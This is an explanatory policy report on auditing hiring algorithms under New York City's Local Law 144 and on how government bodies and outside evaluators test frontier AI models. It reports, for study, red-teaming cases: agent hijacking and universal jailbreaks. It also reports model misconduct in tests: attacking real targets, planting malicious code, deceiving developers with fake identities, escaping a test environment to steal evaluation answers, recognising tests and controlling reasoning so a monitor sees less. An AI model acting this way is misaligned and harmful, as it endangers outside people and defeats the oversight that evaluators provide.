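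Van Bruggen expected to update parliament on the repairs in autumn 2026. In early December it was still unclear from the public record whether the services had finished the new validation or when officers would start using OxRec again.

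## New York City's law on paid audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to get a yearly "bias audit" of certain hiring tools from an independent auditor and post a summary online. Private firms do these audits, whereas the Dutch inspectorate found OxRec's faults by reading the code itself.

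The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has to judge bias audits that it neither carried out nor commissioned. When it reviewed 32 companies' audits, it found one problem. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 problems.

### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, rank or sort job applicants, but only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. The law therefore does not cover an employer that says its recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight, even if another employer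 needs a bias audit for the same software.

The law covers early screening, so it can apply to a tool that sorts résumés even if a person makes the final choice. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it does not cover software that looks for people who have not yet applied.

Employers must also tell applicants about a tool at least 10 business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation every day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

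### How to calculate an impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants the tool advances, and divides it by the highest rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 50 and 40 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8.

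Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

DCWP's rule includes a longer example to show auditors what to do. These are the four largest racial and ethnic groups in it:

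| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Hispanic | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

The Hispanic row is wrong. The same example also breaks each group down by sex, and that breakdown lists 395 Hispanic applicants and 172 selections. The row above has 13 more applicants but 32 more selections, which is impossible. The totals for men and women match the breakdown, so the correct Hispanic ratio is almost certainly 0.84. The agency that checks impact ratios published this mistake in its final rule, after two rounds of public comment.

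### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio does not measure accuracy. A tool that chose applicants at random would get ratios close to 1 in a large sample, though it would be useless for hiring. Testing accuracy would require comparing the tool's choices with how well people later did the job. The selective labels problem would arise here too, because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

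The law requires ratios only for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, not for disability, age or pregnancy. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the required groups. A tool could reject every applicant with a speech impairment without affecting any required figure.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. Employers often use a different cutoff. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The impact ratio, which here is the women's share divided by the men's, is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, the ratio at the interview cutoff is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

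Small groups also make the ratios unreliable. In a second example in the rule, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit," and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. Only 12 of the applicants are Asian women, so two more high scores among them would raise their ratio to 0.56. The example compares 14 groups, some with just four people. One group will probably have a high rate by luck, which lowers every other group's ratio even if the tool is fair.

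DCWP lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, if they explain why and report the group's numbers. This avoids some meaningless figures, but the ratios left out are most often those for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The only ratio below 0.8 in the agency's first example is for a group of 17 Native American women, and an auditor could omit it.

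### Unknown race and other employers' data

Bias audits leave out applicants whose race or sex is unknown. DCWP's first example has 250 such applicants, about 9 percent of the total. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues suggest assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, it would have selected 170 of 640 Black applicants, and their ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool had selected all 250, the ratio would be 1.27.

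Neither extreme is likely. But if Black applicants made up the same share of the unknown group as of everyone else, there would be about 38 of them. If the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would be 0.77, still below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires.

Of the 116 bias audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83 percent were missing data on race or sex for some applicants, and several were missing it for far more applicants than they had it for. In audits that reported the number of applicants whose race or sex was unknown, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, and 28 percent under the milder one.

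DCWP does not allow auditors to infer race, for example from a person's name. That is defensible, since guesses would add errors. An auditor could still narrow the range without guessing by reporting how many applicants of unknown race the tool selected, but the rule does not require this.

An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool. It must contribute its own data if it has any, but there is no minimum share, and DCWP allows pooling even when the employers hire for different kinds of jobs. For example, if an employer's tool advances 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.4. If the employer joins a pool in which other employers' tools advance half of 9,900 men and half of 9,900 women, the pooled ratio is 0.99. Los Angeles similarly dominated California's pooled results, but the Judicial Council published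 how many cases each county supplied. Readers of the hiring audits often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted them.

If there is too little real data, the auditor may use "test data," but DCWP has set no standards for what qualifies. About 16 percent of the reports used it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and one set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. Results like these don't show how the tool treats real applicants.

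### The search for 391 employers' audits

To find out how many employers were complying, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for bias audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked the students' findings, then had Consumer Reports email the employers to ask about any audits or notices the search had missed. The researchers found bias audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

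The students found audits from 18 of 391 employers, which does not prove that most of the others were defying the law. Of the 391, 124 had no New York City job open at the time, and the other 267 had posted 14 audits. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law did not apply to the way it used one. It might also have posted the audit somewhere the students did not find, or be waiting for an auditor. Or it might be breaking the law, because it had never heard of the law or because it had an audit and was hiding the results.

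An outsider can't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but not those that had failed to comply. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, but nobody outside those companies could check.

The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. The search also took place only four months after enforcement began. Gerchick and colleagues kept looking until November 2024 and still found audits from only 31 organizations, including software vendors. These audits covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

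The posted audits are probably not typical either. Of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then removed it before the Cornell search began.

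An employer can have a financial reason to hide a bad audit result, because people suing for discrimination could use a posted audit as evidence. Wright and colleagues argue that such a lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fines. The one settlement they cite was for $365,000, which is less than the theoretical maximum fine, but an employer will compare the cost of a lawsuit with the fine it expects. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025.

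### Who picks and pays the auditor

The employer or the software vendor chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection bars anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool from auditing it. During the audit, the auditor also cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The fee evidently does not count as a financial interest. The bans on employment and investment end with the audit, so an auditor could take a job with the vendor right afterward.

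These rules are stricter than any that applied to COMPAS, whose developer could study its own product. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to avoid reporting bad results. Researchers tried to remove that incentive in an experiment with pollution auditors in India. Gerchick and colleagues could match 13 reports from 2023 with reports from 2024, and in almost every case the same auditor had written both.

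Nobody accredits the auditors. DCWP keeps no list of approved firms, and the law does not require the agency's approval. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asked DCWP to say what makes an audit adequate, pointing out that the law defines the impact ratio but not the procedures for a proper audit (DCWP, *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools Updated*). The final rule specifies the calculations in more detail but leaves much of the rest open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

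Most employers rent their hiring tools from vendors, so they and their auditors usually can't see the code or training data. A mistake like the swapped formulas in OxRec could go unnoticed for years unless it changed the selection rates.

The published reports contain errors that a careful reader could find without statistical training. The highest group's impact ratio is 1 by definition, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits had at least one that did. Some auditors compared everyone with a different group, which can be sensible when the highest group is tiny but departs from the rule. In 86 percent of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the required date when the employer began using the tool. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in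 which that firm concluded that a tool had failed.

### One problem or seventeen

DCWP was supposed to catch such errors. The State Comptroller's office examined the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the results in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI, a consulting firm that sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in the 2025 study. DCI stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but the law firm DLA Piper gives a similar account.

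DCWP relied mainly on complaints, which rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75 percent of the calls never got to the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One operator told a caller to send the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

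Better call handling would not solve the whole problem, because DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool. An applicant whose employer never posted a notice has no way of knowing either, and may not know that software was involved.

DCWP also reviewed 32 companies' bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP has not confirmed these violations, and one company may account for several. Even if only half are real, DCWP missed most of the violations.

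The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. DCWP took the 32 names from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review could find bad audits but not missing ones. The agency keeps no register of bias audits, so it depended on students and volunteers to tell it which ones existed.

DCWP had more help available than most probation departments do. It had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for judging possible violations, and it could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. The Comptroller found that DCWP used neither when it reviewed the 32 companies, so a shortage of expertise can't fully explain the result.

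It is less clear whether the agency had enough legal power. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to start investigations or demand documents. The Comptroller concluded that the agency may look for violations without waiting for a complaint, but rarely does. Both could be partly right, since checking a company's website for an audit requires no special power, but finding out how its recruiters use a score may well require it.

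DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that does not look for violations and does not receive most complaints would have little evidence of whether they were widespread. DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints, train staff, check that employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and ask for demonstrations of the tools.

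Timko and Schmidt report that the agency refused to study why it gets so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations on its own. It also would not commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations, though it said it might look at some of them.

### What changed in 2026

DCWP has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City*, a warning the law firm sent to clients in November 2026, attributes the change to Sam Levine, commissioner since early that year, and to more money and staff. The city also has a new data research division, which, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*, helped recover $131.5 million for food delivery workers and will use its analysts to strengthen wage enforcement. Analysts who can find underpaid workers in company records could probably also check an impact ratio, but it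 is unclear whether the city has asked them to.

The city has similar trouble overseeing its own software. In August 2026, Comptroller Tom DiNapoli followed up on a 2023 audit of how city agencies govern their use of AI. Smart Cities Dive reports that by April the Office of Technology and Innovation had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations. The office, which DCWP has promised to consult about bias audits of hiring software, had not finished setting requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

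The city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, and their risk assessments are voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). DiNapoli said the city still had no complete inventory. The technology office answered that its March report had listed a record number of tools, which suggests that agencies are reporting more tools, though not necessarily all of them. An agency that leaves a tool off the list avoids scrutiny in much the same way as an employer that decides Local Law 144 does not apply to it.

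Laws that the City Council passed in 2025 require an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the risks of agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. In July, City Hall said the budget included six positions for the office, but by late August City Hall had announced nothing more about its work.

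## Governments that must evaluate frontier AI

New York City's consumer agency struggled to judge hiring audits that consist mostly of selection rates and simple ratios. The safety report OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 describes dozens of tests, on subjects from protein design to whether the model misreports its own work. Astra is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several public bodies in Europe and the United States are now responsible for checking such models or the companies that build them, but none seems to have both a large technical staff and the legal power to make a company hand over a model.

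### Who tests and who reads the reports

| Body | Main duty | Access to models | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Doing tests | By agreement with developers | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Doing tests | By agreement with developers | None |
| EU AI Office | Judging developers' work; can also do or commission tests | Legal power to request it since August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of global turnover; restriction or recall of a model |
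| California Office of Emergency Services | Receiving reports | None under SB 53 | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Receiving reports, from January 2027 | None under the RAISE Act | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

AISI is a research organization inside a British government department, not a regulator. It reports more than 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models". In 2026 it published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and studies comparing several models. It also pays for outside research. By February 2026, a fund it set up with partners had reached £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects.

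CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the US Commerce Department. CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements date from May 2026 and allow tests before and after a model's release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI has also published assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. It can test open-weight models without an agreement because anyone can download them.

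The EU has the strongest legal powers, but they are new. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains that the European Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission still calls discussions with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

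The AI Office's unit for evaluating advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission is adding staff, according to the headline of Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The AI Office and the outside evaluators it uses had trouble getting access to some models in the months before August, including Anthropic's Mythos. Britain's AISI got access sooner under a voluntary arrangement and had published its evaluation of Mythos Preview that spring.

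American states mostly receive reports from developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires similar frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires the state to test a model, though Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. California's office mainly handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes, so judging a developer's risk assessment is far from its usual work.

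### What two institutes found at OpenAI

One of the best-documented government evaluations took place in 2025. Most of the public detail comes from the developer, OpenAI, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the team early access to learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. At first it thought OpenAI's other protections made them impossible to exploit. The team then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which plants instructions in material the agent reads while working, and succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had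 logged in. CAISI reported the attack at once, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

AISI's work took longer and needed much deeper access. Starting in May 2025, it tried to defeat the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone misuse biology. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their protections, and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off selected protections so AISI could test the others separately, and disabled the system that would have banned the testers' accounts.

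AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to help with many different prohibited requests. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses AISI found, and AISI attacked again. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described ways to get harmful material into or out of the product without triggering any moderation, and OpenAI blocked these by changing the product's configuration. It addressed other weaknesses by retraining the classifiers that detect prohibited content or changing how it enforced its policies. AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they finished developing one.

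Among the earlier cases, only the Dutch inspectorate and the reviewers of the US federal prison tool had comparable access, and they too found specific mistakes that insiders had missed. But OpenAI chose which collaborations to describe, and both exercises tested whether somebody could break a safeguard, a question with a fairly clear answer. Neither body decided whether the product was safe enough to release. ChatGPT Agent came out in July, while AISI was still testing. The improvement may not have lasted. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems."

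### The developer's own report

A system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, is the main public evidence on safety for most frontier models. Like Northpointe's studies of COMPAS, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is mostly a developer-run study, though it includes short contributions from AISI and several private evaluators. Government assessments may also use the developer's results. CAISI ran independent tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model and used the company's own results alongside them in its assessment.

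OpenAI's main results on Astra's behavior are favorable. The company took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce the next step. An AI monitor flagged misconduct, such as deleting data without permission. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden shortcut. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

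AISI's results in the same card are less reassuring. It simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. During these tests, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. On September 28, AISI announced that Astra behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI writes at the front of the card that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol." Its summary of AISI's findings doesn't include AISI's comparison, which AISI may not have finished when the card came out.

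Both sets of results can be correct, because whether Astra looks better or worse than its predecessor depends on which temptation the evaluator builds into the test. Similarly, Yolo County's form seemed to overstate or understate risk depending on which failures the analyst counted. A government with only OpenAI's tests would have had little reason to suspect the behavior AISI found.

Some of the drop in serious flags, from 73 to 34, could also come from misconduct that the monitor no longer detects. The monitor assesses the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra tends to write less reasoning than Sol and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs.

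OpenAI itself published the evidence for this criticism. Nineteen days after release, it corrected the card, replacing a set of health scores because it had misconfigured the test. It also disclosed that the software for one biology test, now retired, contained a label that revealed how many of the five options were correct. These mistakes resemble the programming errors in the American and Dutch risk tools, and an official who sees only the final scores cannot find them.

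### Three weeks to test a model

Government evaluators are much faster than the agencies that validated risk tools. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished assessing it 22 days later. New York took eleven years to publish a statewide study of COMPAS.

The models also change much faster. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. By July 23, CAISI and AISI had published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which CAISI found better at hacking than GLM-5.2. OpenAI released new models almost as quickly. AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 around the start of May, was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and announced its findings on Astra on September 28. OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models to Astra's system card six days earlier, and it introduced a line of always-on agents built on Astra the day after AISI's announcement.

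AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, performance would be about 2.8 times as high after one year and about 23 times as high after three, the interval that California allows between validations of a pretrial tool. A three-year-old test of a frontier model is useful mainly as a historical record, whereas a county can reasonably use a three-year-old study of a pretrial tool if the tool and the population have stayed the same.

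Tests also become less useful as models improve. Even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. The test therefore can't distinguish Astra from a stronger model. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that.

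A cheap test can also miss what a model can do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning, in a briefing on hacking tests, that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." AISI found that giving agents more computing power changed both their measured ability and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A poorly funded evaluator could report that a model can't carry out an attack that it could complete with more computing time.

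### When the model recognizes the test

The Ohio form gives a defendant the same score whether or not anyone is studying the form, but a frontier model may behave differently when a task looks like a test. Its written reasoning sometimes shows that it has recognized the test. On OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of such recognition in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. In tests by Apollo Research, a private evaluator, the share was 41 percent at one reasoning setting and 51 percent at a higher one. Because of these rates and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misconduct was not substantial evidence about its alignment.

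These figures cover only what the model writes down. OpenAI also tested whether its models could control how they worded their reasoning when instructed to, for example by avoiding certain words. In passages of about a thousand tokens, or word fragments, Astra complied 61 percent of the time and Sol 16 percent. In one case, OpenAI told the models to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. A model that can do this might also recognize a test without mentioning it.

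OpenAI tried to rule out test awareness as the reason for Astra's better results. It removed every coding task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of test awareness, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that awareness expressed in the reasoning does not explain the improvement, but it can't rule out awareness that the model doesn't write down.

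Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra's reasoning often noted that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified actual flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly takes to be fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence about how it would treat real ones. But AISI pointed to incidents where other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their assigned task.

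Making the tests more realistic is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### No equivalent of a rearrest record

Evaluators of frontier AI have nothing like arrest records for the catastrophes that worry governments most, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, so they measure stand-ins. For example, OpenAI tested whether Astra could predict how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. It set the threshold for concern through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Such a test may rank models sensibly, but nobody can check its calibration, because no data show how much more likely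 an attack becomes when a model passes the threshold.

Even when a test can observe misconduct directly, a clean result does not rule out rare cases. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each task, the chance of seeing no misconduct in n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest rate consistent with a clean test at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which is about 3 ÷ n for large n.

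OpenAI's monitor has a top severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and it flagged none of the 54,218 tasks at that level. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 54,218, or about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a million similar tasks a day would produce about 55 such actions daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tasks with no cases. The calculation assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that the tasks resemble ordinary use, although they came from OpenAI's own employees.

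Frontier models are also harder to evaluate because their uses vary so much. A pretrial tool answers a few fixed questions about each defendant, while people use a frontier model for programming, medical questions and laboratory work, with different instructions each time. A small change in the instructions can greatly change the model's behavior. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra's attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs (12 percent) to 2 in 500 (0.4 percent). Neither figure can be taken as Astra's overall rate, because real users will write instructions of both kinds and many others.

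Developers hold much of the information that governments lack. OpenAI monitors most outside use in which Astra operates software tools, and the monitor's flags could become the closest thing to a rearrest record. But OpenAI holds those flags, and its privacy commitments mean a detailed explanation isn't always available. The system card describes Astra's training only in general terms. Governments see even less of unreleased models, which can already do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, said, "We learned of it from a corporate blog."

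The incident reports that California and New York require could start to fill this gap, but they will be comparable only if developers classify incidents the same way. If one company reports every escape from a test environment and another reports only those that harm somebody, the more candid company will look more dangerous.

### A government test that reached real people

Unlike a badly run validation of a risk tool, which produces a wrong number, a badly run test of an AI agent can hurt people outside the laboratory. This nearly happened in an AISI test in July 2026.

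According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five of that model's runs, and the tenth was one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

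In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert.

Some of the causes were AISI's own mistakes. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no real-time monitoring of the runs. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

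AISI is among the best-equipped government evaluators, so a state office or small national agency doing the same work would probably make more mistakes and take longer to notice them. Evaluating frontier AI therefore also requires secure computers and people who can stop a test, which no probation department needed. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding live monitoring. It also learned quickly from such attacks. The simulated exercises in Astra's system card, published 37 days after the alert, were based on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects.

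### Advantages that counties never had

In other ways, national governments are better placed than California's counties. California's law made dozens of counties responsible for testing their own tools. Only a few companies build frontier models, and one sound evaluation can serve a whole country, or several countries if their institutes share results. A national institute can also hire specialists whom Modoc County could not afford and would not have enough work for.

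Evaluators can also create their own cases, while Modoc could only wait for more arrests. AISI could run the same exercise 499 times, change the instructions and run it 500 more. Creating cases also removes much of the selective labels problem, because an evaluator can give a model the same request with a safeguard on and then off.

These advantages make the record of county probation departments a poor guide to what AISI or CAISI can find. That record is more relevant to California's and New York's offices, which must read reports about systems they can't inspect. New York City's consumer agency had a workbook and technical colleagues to help it judge hiring audits, but it didn't use either.

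The review of the US federal prison tool is a closer comparison for the national institutes. The Justice Department corrected the coding mistakes the reviewers found but kept using the tool despite the racial disparities. AISI and CAISI are in a weaker position, because they need companies' consent to access unreleased models and can't order any change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting the US government block risky training, but no such power exists yet. The EU can order changes, but when those powers began, its evaluation unit was about a third the size of AISI's technical staff.

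### Predictions that could fail

If the earlier cases are a good guide, the next two years should go roughly as follows:

| Prediction | Earlier evidence | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own tests will remain the main public evidence about new frontier models. | COMPAS in New York and Wisconsin | In 2027, government bodies publish their own results on at least half of the new flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within a month of release. |
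| Government tests will give less favorable results than developers' tests of the same behavior in the same model. | The comparison of designers' and independent studies by Singh, Grann and Fazel | By the end of 2028, at least half of the published pairs show equal or more favorable government results. |
| Developers will fix specific flaws quickly but will not hold back a model because a government body found a broader tendency to misbehave. | The US federal prison tool | By the end of 2028, a developer delays or withdraws a model and gives such a finding as the reason. |
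| The EU AI Office will rely on discussions and will not fine a frontier developer over its handling of serious risks. | New York City's hiring law | The Commission imposes such a fine by August 2028. |
| The state offices will collect reports without checking them. | California counties' compliance pages and New York City's hiring law | By the end of 2028, either office publishes its own finding that a developer's report was wrong or incomplete. |

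Some evidence already supports the prediction about specific flaws and broader tendencies. OpenAI fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day, and it released Astra with a system card that included AISI's finding about simulated attacks. The prediction about EU fines is the least certain. New York City's agency had little reason to expect a disaster if it did nothing. The AI Office, however, received its powers days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and members of parliament and dozens of experts were already urging it to use them.

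## Outside evaluators of frontier AI

In October 2026, Anthropic brought six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into its offices. They got much the same access to internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

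METR is a third-party evaluator, meaning that it tests or audits AI systems but is neither their developer nor part of the government. Such evaluators can supply expertise that many governments lack, but not legal authority, and they usually see only what the company agrees to show them. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported far more honestly when the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of frontier AI developers, but its law lets each developer hire its own auditor.

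### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. Britain's AI Security Institute is also a donor, and METR earns a little more from a contract to advise the EU AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier companies. But the companies give it access to their models and a large supply of free tokens, the units they use to measure usage. METR relies on these for evaluations, research and engineering, so a company could make its work much harder by withdrawing them.

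METR lists 27 technical staff, about a quarter as many as the British institute. It discloses that some staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which criticizes METR's arrangement with Anthropic, quotes this disclosure and argues that the standards for accountants would probably rule METR out. That may be right, but a government that applied those standards strictly would have few experts to choose from.

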